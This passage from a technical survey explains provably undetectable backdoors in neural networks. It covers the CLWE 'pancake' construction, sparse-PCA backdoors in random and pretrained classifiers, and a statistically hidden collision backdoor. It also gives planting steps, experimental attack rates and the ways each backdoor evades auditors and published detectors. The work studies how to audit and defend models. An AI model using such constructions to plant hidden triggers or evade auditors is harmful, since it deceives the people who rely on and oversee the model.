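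The auditor may inspect the training data, the phases and every weight. The output weights give the auditor no extra information, because the honest algorithm computes them from the gᵢ and the data. The theorem therefore holds for any efficient way of training the output weights, including methods meant to make linear classifiers robust.

Spectral tests compute how much a set of vectors varies in each direction and look for a direction that stands out, but with pancakes no direction does. For a key with ten nonzero entries, the slabs are 0.16 apart, while the bell curve that governs them has a standard deviation of 1. Sampling a smooth curve at such closely spaced, regular points reproduces its average properties almost perfectly. The variance along the secret direction therefore differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, and no realistic number of vectors could reveal the difference.

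Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier proofs about a broader class of tests, algorithms that use only the averages of functions over the samples. These algorithms need more than polynomial effort to solve problems closely related to pancakes. But a polynomial number of vectors contains enough information to identify the secret direction, and an auditor with unlimited time could try every direction until the slabs appeared. So this backdoor is computationally undetectable but not statistically undetectable.

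### Honest code with dishonest random numbers

Snoogle can plant the backdoor without changing the training code. If Snoogle supplies the random numbers, it can use pancake vectors and still give the bank a valid cryptographic proof (verifiable computation) that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data.

Publishing the random numbers would not help either, because the bank could not tell them from Gaussian ones. It would need some assurance about where they came from, which the section on defences discusses. Reviewing source code is also a weaker safeguard here than it was against signatures. The program that generated the random numbers may contain a malicious line, but the theorem implies that the delivered model contains no trace of it that an efficient auditor can recognise.

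### Lattice results from 2026

The guarantee depends on the lattice assumption, and several attacks on lattice cryptography appeared in 2026. The most prominent concerns structured lattices, whose algebraic symmetry allows shorter keys and faster encryption. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on these lattices in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

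Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that we can no longer assume that quantum computers cannot solve Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured versions of LWE, while generic LWE apparently remains unbroken. The Cryptography Incident Review Group reached a similar view in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind them.

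The backdoor relies on unstructured lattices. Its proof starts from arbitrary lattices, and the gᵢ have no algebraic symmetry for the new algorithm to exploit. The theorem would still formally hold even if CLWE had a quasi-polynomial attack, because it rules out only polynomial-time auditors, but a trainer would need a much larger key for the same protection.

The new algorithm is also far from practical. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm's advantage appears only when the algebraic structure has an extremely large degree. Current standards use degrees between 256 and 1,024.

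One result from September does concern unstructured LWE. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm that runs in time 2 to a power proportional to n/ln ln n, but only for certain combinations of modulus and error size. The improvement over exponential time is also very slight, because ln ln n is about 1.9 when n is a thousand and only 2.6 when n is a million.

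Other classical attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem requires exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, derives a slightly subexponential attack on structured LWE and extends the method to LWE without structure. The paper is presented as an exposition, not a practical attack, and its method would begin to give an advantage only at astronomical sizes.

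In July, Anthropic also published an improved attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. Recovering a HAWK key means finding a hidden transformation between two structured lattices (The Hacker News, 2026), which is a different problem from CLWE. As of early December 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm is known for CLWE or unstructured LWE, but the year's results make it harder to treat decades without an attack as strong evidence that none exists.

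### A working implementation and its tests

The 2022 paper contains no code. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues built the whole construction with numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work, showing that it does not need specialist cryptographic tools.

The main difficulty was drawing vectors from the pancake distribution. Their first method draws ordinary Gaussian vectors and keeps those whose shift falls near a half-integer. It kept about one vector in five in their initial check, but it becomes very slow as τ shrinks. For the largest keys and the tightest τ they considered, it would have needed between 10 million and 100 million attempts to produce 1,200 vectors. Their second method picks a slab with the correct probability, picks a position within the slab, and adds Gaussian noise in all other directions. It samples the distribution exactly and discards no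 vectors.

The main test model had 64 input coordinates, a key with ten nonzero entries, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. It classified 68.8 percent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean model. Adding the key to the inputs flipped 86.9 percent of its predictions. Under the theorem, nearly all should flip, but τ was set too high. With τ = 0.1, the bound √m · τ is about 3.5, too large to guarantee a flip. Reducing τ to 0.001 lowered the bound to 0.035, and the key then flipped at least 99.8 percent of predictions with either sampling method.

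They then ran six statistical tests that compared the backdoored model with Gaussian noise or with a clean model. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence of a difference.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether the entries of the gᵢ follow the bell curve | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | Whether those entries are normally distributed | p = 0.178 |
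| Marchenko–Pastur | Directions with more variance than noise should have | No outliers |
| Output scores | Whether the two models' raw scores have the same distribution | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | How often each model gives each answer | p = 0.737 |
| Margin shape | How confidence varies across inputs, after rescaling | p = 0.306 |

No test detected a difference. Collins and colleagues repeated two of the tests at ten settings, with up to 128 input coordinates and keys with 5 to 40 nonzero entries, and again found no difference. With the tighter τ, the key flipped at least 99.9 percent of predictions at every setting.

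They did not try the lattice reduction itself, auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers, further training of the backdoored model, or adding noise to inputs as a defence. They caution that their results do not show that keys of these sizes are secure.

Passing the tests is no evidence for the hardness assumption. The assumption covers every efficient algorithm, but the experiment tried only six, and the three that examine the weights measure properties that pancakes necessarily share with Gaussian noise. A single entry of gᵢ mixes a little of the secret direction with a lot of ordinary noise, so its distribution is almost exactly Gaussian. The variance test fails for the reason given above. Both facts would hold even if there were a fast algorithm for CLWE.

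The researchers worried that their tests of the models' behaviour might be too weak to detect anything, so they ran the same tests on two clean models. Again, no test found a difference. That comparison can show that a test does not give false positives, but not that it would detect a real backdoor. A better check would be to plant a crude backdoor with an obvious statistical defect and see whether the tests detected it.

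Collins and colleagues expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the coordinates, but found no such trend. In the 2022 proof, the difficulty comes from the number of nonzero entries in the key, so keys with the fewest nonzero entries should be the easiest to find. Their smallest key has five nonzero entries among 64 coordinates. An auditor would only have to search for slabs in five dimensions for each of the about 7.6 million possible choices of coordinates, which is feasible. The backdoor still passed both of the tests they ran at that size.

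### What the key is worth

The construction has limits even if the lattice assumption is true. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that both white-box constructions in the 2022 paper, this one and one that uses ReLU units and sparse PCA (see the next section), apply only to networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer also has to stay random, whereas most neural networks start from random weights and then train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial weights could survive this training.

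Using the backdoor can also expose it, because the difference between a triggered input and its original is the key. A bank that keeps both versions of an application can check this by taking the inner product of their difference with each gᵢ. For an unrelated vector, each inner product has about a 1 in 500 chance of landing within 0.001 of a half-integer, so finding all 1,200 that close would confirm that the difference is the key. Collins and colleagues raise a similar concern about logs in general, since the same offset recurs every time someone uses the key.

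The most damaging criticism is that an efficient attacker without the key can outdo someone who has it. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

The formula for the features makes this plausible. When an input moves a distance r in a typical direction, the correlation between its old and new features is about e^(−2π²r²). At r = ½ the correlation is below 1 percent, so the old and new features are almost unrelated and the model's answer may well change. The ten-entry key has a length of 6.3, more than twelve times that distance.

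As a control in their implementation, Collins and colleagues added a random fake key to the inputs, and it flipped 48.9 percent of predictions. They read this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but it also means that an attacker who knows nothing can flip about half of all decisions with one random vector. If successive attempts are roughly independent, at least one of five would succeed on more than 95 percent of inputs.

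This is in tension with the motivation for the construction. Goldwasser and colleagues cite some theoretical and experimental evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial examples, which would make a planted weakness in such a network more valuable. The key still has one advantage, which is that it works on the first attempt and without access to the model, so a loan applicant who cannot run the bank's classifier would have a reason to buy the key. Someone with the weights can test random changes in private until one works, and could do the same with a model that Snoogle had trained honestly.

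## Sparse hidden directions in random and pretrained networks

The pancake backdoor hides a periodic pattern that barely changes the variance of the weights in any direction. Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a white-box backdoor for ReLU networks, in which the weights vary more along a secret direction than along others. An auditor who knew that direction could easily measure the extra variance, so the backdoor stays hidden only if the direction is hard to find among an enormous number of candidates. In May 2026, two groups tried to apply the idea to ordinary trained image classifiers.

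### Sparse PCA detection

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In sparse PCA, the direction has only a few nonzero entries. The detection problem gives an auditor n vectors with d coordinates each and asks which of two distributions they came from:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

The first is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. In the second, the variance is 1 + θ along v, an unknown vector of length 1 with k nonzero entries.

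Suppose d and n are both 10,000, θ is 0.4, and v has k = 50 equal nonzero entries. Each of those 50 coordinates has variance 1.008 instead of 1, and each pair of them has covariance θ/k = 0.008 instead of 0. An auditor who estimates each covariance from 10,000 vectors makes a random error of about 1/√n = 0.01, which is larger than the effect. Only 2,500 of the 100 million entries in the full covariance table are slightly raised. They begin to stand out individually when θ/k exceeds 1/√n, which happens when θ exceeds k/√n = 0.5.

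An auditor with unlimited time could check every set of 50 coordinates for unusual variance. According to *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019), detection is possible in principle once θ reaches about √(k log d / n), but the best known efficient algorithms need about k/√n as long as k is not much larger than √n. Ignoring constants, these limits are 0.21 and 0.5 in the example. Between them, the vectors contain enough information to detect a hidden direction, but the exhaustive search would have to check about 10¹³⁵ sets of coordinates.

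### The planted clique conjecture

The main evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap comes from a problem about graphs. In a random graph on N points, each pair is joined with probability one half. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and the largest one in such a graph has about 2 log₂ N points, or 40 for a million points. The planted clique problem is to tell whether someone has picked K points in the graph and joined every pair among them. Efficient algorithms succeed when K is at least of the order of √N, which is 1,000 for a million points. The planted clique conjecture is that no efficient algorithm succeeds when K grows more slowly than √N.

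A planted clique resembles a sparse direction because it puts a block of ones into a table of random zeros and ones, much as v puts a block of raised entries into the covariance table. Berthet and Rigollet (2012), in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, found that the tests they could compute efficiently needed a stronger signal than the best possible test, and they linked this gap to planted cliques by a reduction. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2018), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, extended this to the exact Gaussian problem above, but for k well below √n, the signal strengths they showed to be hard did not reach those at which known algorithms succeed.

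Brennan and Bresler removed the shortfall by combining a random-rotation variant of that reduction with a step that subsamples the data. Assuming the conjecture, sparse PCA detection is hard for θ up to about k/√n for every k below √n, in a version of the problem that lets k and θ vary slightly. For very sparse directions, a second reduction requires a much weaker assumption. It turns the graph into a covariance matrix and then into vectors. Even if somebody found an efficient algorithm for cliques well below √N, detection would stay hard for k up to a small power of n, at most n^(1/6), which is only 10 when n is a million. The backdoors in this section use a k closer to √d, so they rely on the conjecture at or near full strength.

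*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2015) provides evidence that does not depend on cliques, by proving that a natural semidefinite program, a standard tool for problems of this type, cannot solve the detection problem. Still, the planted clique conjecture is weaker support than the lattice assumption behind the pancake backdoor. Checking all small sets of points finds a planted clique in quasi-polynomial time, so the conjecture cannot justify more than quasi-polynomial security. Also, no encryption in everyday use would fail if the conjecture were false.

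### The backdoor for random ReLU networks

The honest algorithm draws m Gaussian vectors gᵢ and computes the features ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩). It answers +1 if the average feature exceeds a threshold τ, and −1 otherwise. Training sets only τ. The dishonest trainer instead draws the gᵢ from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a secret vector with d^α nonzero entries for some α below one half. This vector is the backdoor key, and the trigger adds λv to the input.

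If Z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(Z) is σ/√(2π). For an ordinary input of length 1, σ is about 1 and the average feature is about 0.40. Adding λv to an input perpendicular to v raises the variance to 1 + λ²(1 + θ). With θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, σ becomes 3.8 and the average feature 1.52, far above any threshold that suits ordinary inputs. The trigger can get a refused loan approved, but not the reverse.

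The proof of undetectability is the same reduction as for the cosine network, with sparse PCA detection in place of the pancake problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch and say that they made no effort to optimise the construction. It is hardly usable as a classifier, because the average feature is close to 0.40 for every input of length 1, so a threshold can barely separate the inputs. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, likewise note that training a single threshold severely limits what the network can learn. The trigger is also longer than the input, because the theorem requires λ to exceed 1/θ and θ is at most 1.

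The key also gives its holder little advantage. A random vector of length 3 raises the average feature to 1.26, which is far above the threshold too. An attacker who has never seen the key can match its effect exactly with a vector only √(1 + θ) times as long, or 22 percent longer in this example.

### Why the advantage is not negligible

This backdoor cannot meet the 2022 definition of undetectability, which requires an auditor's advantage to be negligible, because an auditor can gain a larger advantage by summing the squares of all the weights. For m vectors with d coordinates, the expected total is md in a clean network and md + mθ in a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of about √(2md). If m equals d, the expected totals differ by θ/√2 standard deviations, however large the network is. An auditor who sets a threshold halfway between them has an advantage of about 0.28θ, which is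 0.14 when θ is 0.5.

With a fixed θ, then, the advantage does not even tend to zero. The lemma in the 2022 paper allows θ to be any constant when m is proportional to d, but the region that Brennan and Bresler prove hard ends at about k/√m, which shrinks towards zero when k is d raised to a power below one half. For d = m = 1,000,000 and k = 251, the region ends near θ = 0.25. The trainer can fix this by choosing a smaller θ for a larger network, but the trigger must then be longer, since λ must exceed 1/θ.

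Summing squares therefore gives the auditor an advantage of at least about 0.28/λ. To make this advantage negligible, the trainer would need a trigger longer than any polynomial in d. With triggers of reasonable length, the advantage can approach zero as the network grows, but only slowly.

The planted clique problem has the same limitation. A planted clique adds edges, so counting edges detects a clique of 100 among a million points with an advantage of about 0.003. For a clique of K among N points, this advantage shrinks only like K²/N. Choudhary and colleagues therefore attribute the vanishing rate in their theorem to the planted clique conjecture. They also note that known subexponential algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a negligible bound.

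### A reference for pretrained models

A pretrained classifier has no obvious reference distribution, because its weights are the product of a long optimisation on real data and nobody can write down how such weights are distributed. (Language models raise the same problem, which a later section takes up.)

Choudhary and colleagues construct the missing distribution by adding noise. They start from a clean classifier f and change only its fully connected layers, which come at the end and turn the features extracted by the rest of the network into a score for each class. Each column of weights in such a layer feeds one output. From f they derive two models:

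- In the reference model, each selected column w becomes w + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ in every coordinate.
- In the backdoored model, the column becomes w + η + ξs. The secret sparse direction s is the same for all columns in the layer, and ξ is a random number with standard deviation σ, drawn afresh for each column.

An auditor who could tell these models apart could also solve sparse PCA detection:

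1. Take a batch of vectors yⱼ, either plain Gaussian or with extra variance along a sparse direction.
2. Replace each selected column wⱼ by wⱼ + τyⱼ.
3. Give the model to the auditor and repeat the verdict.

Plain vectors produce the reference model, and the others produce the backdoored model with θ = σ²/τ². The unknown distribution of trained weights no longer matters, because the wⱼ are fixed numbers that appear in both models. The theorem holds even if the auditor has a copy of f and can subtract it.

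For networks with several fully connected layers, the proof replaces clean layers with backdoored ones one at a time and adds up the auditor's advantage from each replacement. However, the secret direction in one layer depends on the random numbers in the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no efficient auditor can recover the direction from the earlier weights, but the proof needs the stronger claim that such an auditor can learn nothing useful about the direction from them. This problem does not affect networks with a single fully connected layer, including two of the three networks they tested.

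The reference model must also be shown to be clean. A classifier's margin is the gap between its two highest scores. If the noise changes every score by less than half the margin, the classifier's answer stays the same. The reference model agreed with f on 97.17 to 99.97 percent of test images, and its accuracy stayed within 0.24 percentage points of f's.

### Attack success and existing detectors

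The experiments used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (house-number digits), and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Data | Network | Accuracy of f | Accuracy of reference | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success |
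|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
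| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The trigger changes each pixel value by at most 24 out of 255 and makes the network assign the image to a class the attacker chose in advance. The trigger is the same for every image, so anyone who compares one triggered image with its original can reuse it. Success on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points.

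Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors on ten backdoored models and ten reference models for each row of the table. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change to the input that forces one class, FeatureRE searches the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. The detectors' mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 respectively, and 0.12 overall.

These averages make the detectors look slightly better than they are. Each advantage is an absolute difference between two rates, each measured on ten models, so chance alone pushes it above zero. A program that flagged a third of all models at random would average an advantage of about 0.17. With the models pooled, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference models, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, a difference that chance would produce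 only about 2 percent of the time, so it may have detected a real difference between the two groups. None of the three detectors checks the weights for a hidden direction or takes the model's accuracy into account.

### Whether noise is a reason to reject a model

Eggen and colleagues object that the reference is "no longer a naturally occurring model weight distribution", since ordinary training does not end by adding Gaussian noise to the last layer. They also object that the proof assumes ReLU units, while many newer networks use smoother functions. The second objection matters less for undetectability, because the comparison with sparse PCA concerns only the weights. The proof uses ReLU to show that the trigger's signal gets through the network and that noise leaves the answers unchanged.

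Choudhary and colleagues anticipate the main objection, arguing that it does not matter whether any honest pipeline produces the reference models. These noised models give the same answers as f, which is clean, so any sound detector has to pass them. A detector that passes them must also pass nearly as many backdoored models, or it would solve sparse PCA detection.

The premise is only approximately true. The margin argument covers typical inputs, but a backdoor relies on atypical ones. Even on ordinary test images, the noise changed nearly 3 percent of answers in the worst case. As a partial check, the researchers applied the backdoored model's trigger to f and to the reference model. Its average success rates on the two differed by less than one percentage point.

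The argument also assumes that the auditor's only task is to decide whether a backdoor exists. A bank can have a stricter policy and refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights. It would refuse some harmless models, but none from honest suppliers if they never add such noise. The theorem does not rule out this policy, because it compares noised models only with other noised models. Under the 2022 definition, it establishes undetectability with respect to a Train that adds noise as its last step, so it does not cover a bank that prescribed a training procedure without that step.

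Enforcing the policy is easy if the attacker started from a public model, since the auditor can subtract the original weights and inspect what remains. Otherwise the auditor has to recognise added noise in unfamiliar weights, which may be difficult because trained weights look much like noise themselves. Eggen and colleagues describe them as a few directions shaped by the data on top of a nearly uniform random bulk. The policy would also burden honest developers if they began adding noise for their own reasons, such as privacy. Noised models would then be a natural reference, and the objection would no longer be convincing.

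### The tested models and the theorem's conditions

A more serious problem is that the tested backdoors are far stronger than the theorem's formula suggests. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where t is the number of altered columns. For the Vision Transformer, d is 384, k is 19 and t is 10, so the formula gives about 0.77k, or 15. The experiments used θ between 337k and 660k, or roughly 6,400 to 12,500. For ResNet-18, the formula gives 0.79k and the experiments used 419k to 1,164k. For the first fully connected layer of the ConvNet, the formula gives 0.46k and the experiments used 128k to 512k.

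Choudhary and colleagues reply that θ/k does not grow with the width of the layer, which is compatible with a condition about very large networks. But such a condition allows any value of θ/k at any single size, so it gives no assurance about these particular models. The sample size is also a problem, because the hardness results for this regime require k to be smaller than the square root of the number of vectors, which is about 3 for ten columns.

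At these strengths, an auditor who had f, the kind of auditor the theorem was supposed to cover, would need no sophisticated algorithm. After subtracting the original weights from the Vision Transformer's last layer, the auditor would typically find about 94 percent of the remaining sum of squares along one direction, even at the lowest θ that the researchers used. With pure noise, the share would be about 13 percent.

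An accuracy test is an efficient audit, so it should not distinguish backdoored models from reference models if the backdoor is undetectable. On CIFAR-10, however, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 86.8 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3 percent with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, flagging every model below 85 percent gives an advantage of about 0.9. The test would be much weaker for the Vision Transformer, which lost only 0.2 points on the same data.

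The successful attacks and the proof concern different ranges of θ, so the attacks do not refute the theorem. Within the range that the formula suggests for the Vision Transformer, the hidden pattern would add at most about 4 percent as much to the weights' sum of squares as the noise does, and the noise barely affects the network's answers. The experiments do not establish whether a trigger would still work in that range. They also choose the direction by optimising against the network itself, whereas the theorem assumes a random draw. The argument that auditors cannot predict the optimised direction is informal and rests on the fact that different runs end in different places.

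A bank that downloads one model would still struggle to notice the drop in accuracy, because it does not know how accurate f was. A ResNet-18 that scores 78 percent might just be badly trained. The attacker can also recover most of the lost accuracy. When the researchers retrained the last layers of the CIFAR-10 ConvNet on about 500 clean images, one pass raised its accuracy from 74.1 to 79.1 percent, and attack success stayed above 99 percent through 20 passes. An attacker could do this before releasing the model, although the weights would then no longer have the form that the proof requires.

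The same retraining gave mixed results as a defence. After 20 passes, attack success fell from 80.4 to 3.1 percent for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but only from 75.5 to 71.1 percent for the ConvNet on the same data.

### A version without added noise

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference by changing trained weights directly, without adding noise to hide the change. They increase the variance of one layer's weights along a sparse direction, then merge that layer into the output layer so that the architecture looks normal. The direction approximates the one that separates two classes inside the network, such as ships and trucks, and the trigger pushes images of the first class towards the second. Every network that can distinguish two classes has such a direction, and the researchers conclude that an attacker only needs to identify a backdoor channel, not plant one. Their attack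 is therefore close to an ordinary adversarial example, with the weights modified to make it more reliable.

They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it. Their auditor knows θ, can estimate the secret direction, and must decide whether the weights came from the unknown distribution of clean weights or from a version with extra variance. They expect this to be hard because trained networks already have high-variance directions, which would cause false alarms.

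The difficulty here differs from that in sparse PCA. Once the auditor can estimate the direction, no vast search remains, but the auditor still doesn't know how much variance a clean network would have along it. Training several clean networks for comparison might provide that baseline. Eggen and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that the client has too little data, computing power or expertise, which fits the bank better than a large model repository or a government laboratory. They also acknowledge that they have no well-defined range for θ, only the intuition that it should be small.

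The researchers tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with 16 combinations of network, data and class pair. The triggers succeeded 93 percent of the time on average, but they also fooled the corresponding clean models 53 percent of the time. The backdoor's effect varied greatly. It raised the Vision Transformer's error from 0 to 89 percent for one pair of blood-cell types, but only from 91 to 95 percent for automobiles and trucks. The comparison probably overstates the backdoor's effect, because the researchers optimised the triggers on the backdoored model, and triggers optimised on the clean model might have fooled it more often. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3 points for the Vision Transformer and by up to 9 for ResNet-18.

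Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. Eggen and colleagues also tried removing little-used weights, limiting the size of large ones, adding random noise and training further. They report that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, though some came close in individual cases. Limiting large weights reduced the success rate of one ResNet-18 attack on tissue images from 88 to 35 percent, not far above the 27 percent the same trigger achieved on a clean model.

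## Backdoors hidden even from auditors with unlimited computing power

The pancake and sparse-direction backdoors leave patterns in the weights that an auditor with unlimited time could find by trying every direction. Bogdanov and colleagues removed that weakness in a paper at the ICML conference in 2026. In their construction, honest models contain the same kind of hidden patterns as backdoored ones, and the only difference is that the dishonest trainer knows where one of them is.

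Their guarantee uses total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

d(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The sum runs over all outcomes x and becomes an integral for continuous quantities such as weights. If P gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. An auditor's verdict of "backdoored" is an event, so the distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models is the largest advantage any auditor can achieve in telling them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

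### Different inputs with almost the same output

This backdoor lets the key holder change the input while the model's output stays almost exactly the same, whereas the earlier backdoors change the model's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that deep networks ignore many changes that matter to their task. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input whose true label has changed while the model's prediction has not. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly invariant classifiers still label it a 3.

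A certificate of robustness does not rule out such failures. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier that had been proven to label 87 percent of test images correctly under any change within a set limit. When they altered images by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with human labellers on only 12 percent of them.

Bogdanov and colleagues use a looser definition that ignores true labels. Two different inputs x and x′ form a δ-collision for a model M if

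‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where M(x) is the list of numbers that the model outputs and ‖·‖ is ordinary length. They define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output gap that any efficient attacker can produce without the key, and the denominator is the largest gap that the key holder ever gets.

The looser definition makes the backdoor less alarming than the name "adversarial example" suggests. The trigger adds the same vector of +1s and −1s to every input. In an ordinary greyscale image, this invisibly shifts each pixel by one level out of 255, and a good model should give nearly the same output for both images anyway. To do harm, the key holder would have to add a large multiple of the vector, which hides the picture in noise while the model still treats it as the original. That might defeat a system that compares photographs, but the vector has to be random,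 so the key holder cannot choose what the change depicts.

### Three conditions on the network

The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers with n inputs and m outputs, where m is smaller than n. Training never changes it.
- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.
- The inputs are lists of whole numbers within a fixed range.

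Random compressing matrices are used in data processing to reduce the number of coordinates. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 shows that they roughly preserve the distances between points in a fixed set. But this condition excludes most networks, because they train their first layer, which would disturb the planted pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other random compressing matrices would also work, but they have not proved it.

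The second condition requires that the later layers not stretch distances, so that a near-collision in the first layer remains one at the output and the trigger works. It also requires that they not shrink distances, so that nobody can find collisions in those layers that bypass the first layer. Ordinary ReLU units fail the requirement not to shrink distances because they turn every negative number into zero. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01, satisfy it.

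Later layers also cannot reduce the number of coordinates, since any layer that does so maps some distinct points to the same point. The theorem therefore does not apply to a classifier that ends with ten scores. It suits embedding models, which turn each input into a long list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.

Vafa (2026) says in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, that the construction has no hard limit on depth. However, each layer of leaky ReLU units with factor 0.01 can reduce the guaranteed strength a hundredfold, so a deeper network needs a much stronger pattern in its first layer.

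The third condition is necessary because a compressing matrix sends some nonzero vectors to exactly zero, and standard linear algebra finds them. Over the real numbers, anyone could add such a vector to an input and get a perfect collision. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, explain that requiring whole numbers does not prevent this by itself, since an attacker can scale the vector up until rounding hardly matters. Bounding the size of the entries limits this scaling, so the rounding error still matters.

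Real data can make the trigger awkward to use. A pure white pixel is already at its maximum value, so adding 1 puts it out of range. If every entry of an input must be 0 or 1, only one possible input stays within range when the key is added. The formal definition allows entries to fall outside the original range by one.

### Planting the vector

The trainer builds the first layer as follows:

1. Draw a secret vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. This is the backdoor key.
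2. For each of the m rows, draw a target b from the Gaussian distribution that an honest row's inner product with z would have, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n. Here κ is a very small number.
3. Draw the row from the Gaussian distribution, conditioned on its inner product with z being exactly b.

In the third step, the trainer draws an ordinary Gaussian row g and adds (b − ⟨g, z⟩)/n times z, so that the row's inner product with z equals b. Suppose n = 4, z = (1, −1, −1, 1), g = (0.8, 0.3, −1.1, 0.4) and b = 0. Then ⟨g, z⟩ = 2, so the trainer subtracts 0.5z and gets (0.3, 0.8, −0.6, −0.1), whose inner product with z is 0. With 1,000 inputs, the correction changes each weight by only about 0.03, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

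The rest of the training follows the normal procedure. To use the backdoor, the key holder adds z to an input x. The first layer then computes Ax + Az, and since Az is almost zero, every later layer receives nearly the same numbers as it would for x alone.

For n = 1,000 and m = 50, the smallest κ the theorem allows is on the order of 2^(−n/m), or about one in a million. Changing a single input by 1 typically moves the first layer's output by a distance of about 7, and adding an unrelated vector of +1s and −1s moves it by about 224. Adding the key also changes all 1,000 inputs, but it moves the output by at most 0.0002, ignoring constants.

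### Why the first layer still looks Gaussian

An honest matrix also has vectors like z. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and for each of the 50 rows, about one in 2²⁰ has an inner product within the limit κ. About one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ therefore meets the limit for all 50 rows, which leaves a few solutions. More exactly, κ must be more than 1.25 times 2⁻²⁰ for honest matrices to have solutions. At twice 2⁻²⁰, they have about ten billion on average. If the trainer chose a much smaller κ, almost no honest matrix would have a vector like the planted one, and an unlimited auditor could recognise the planted vector.

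The construction does distort the distribution slightly. A matrix with twice as many solutions could have come from twice as many choices of z, so the dishonest trainer is twice as likely to produce it. If N(A) is the number of solutions for a matrix A, then

density of A when backdoored = Gaussian density of A × N(A) / average of N.

If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the backdoored and honest distributions would be identical. Some algebraic constructions in cryptography have this property. Here the number varies from matrix to matrix, so Bogdanov and colleagues had to prove that it stays close to its average.

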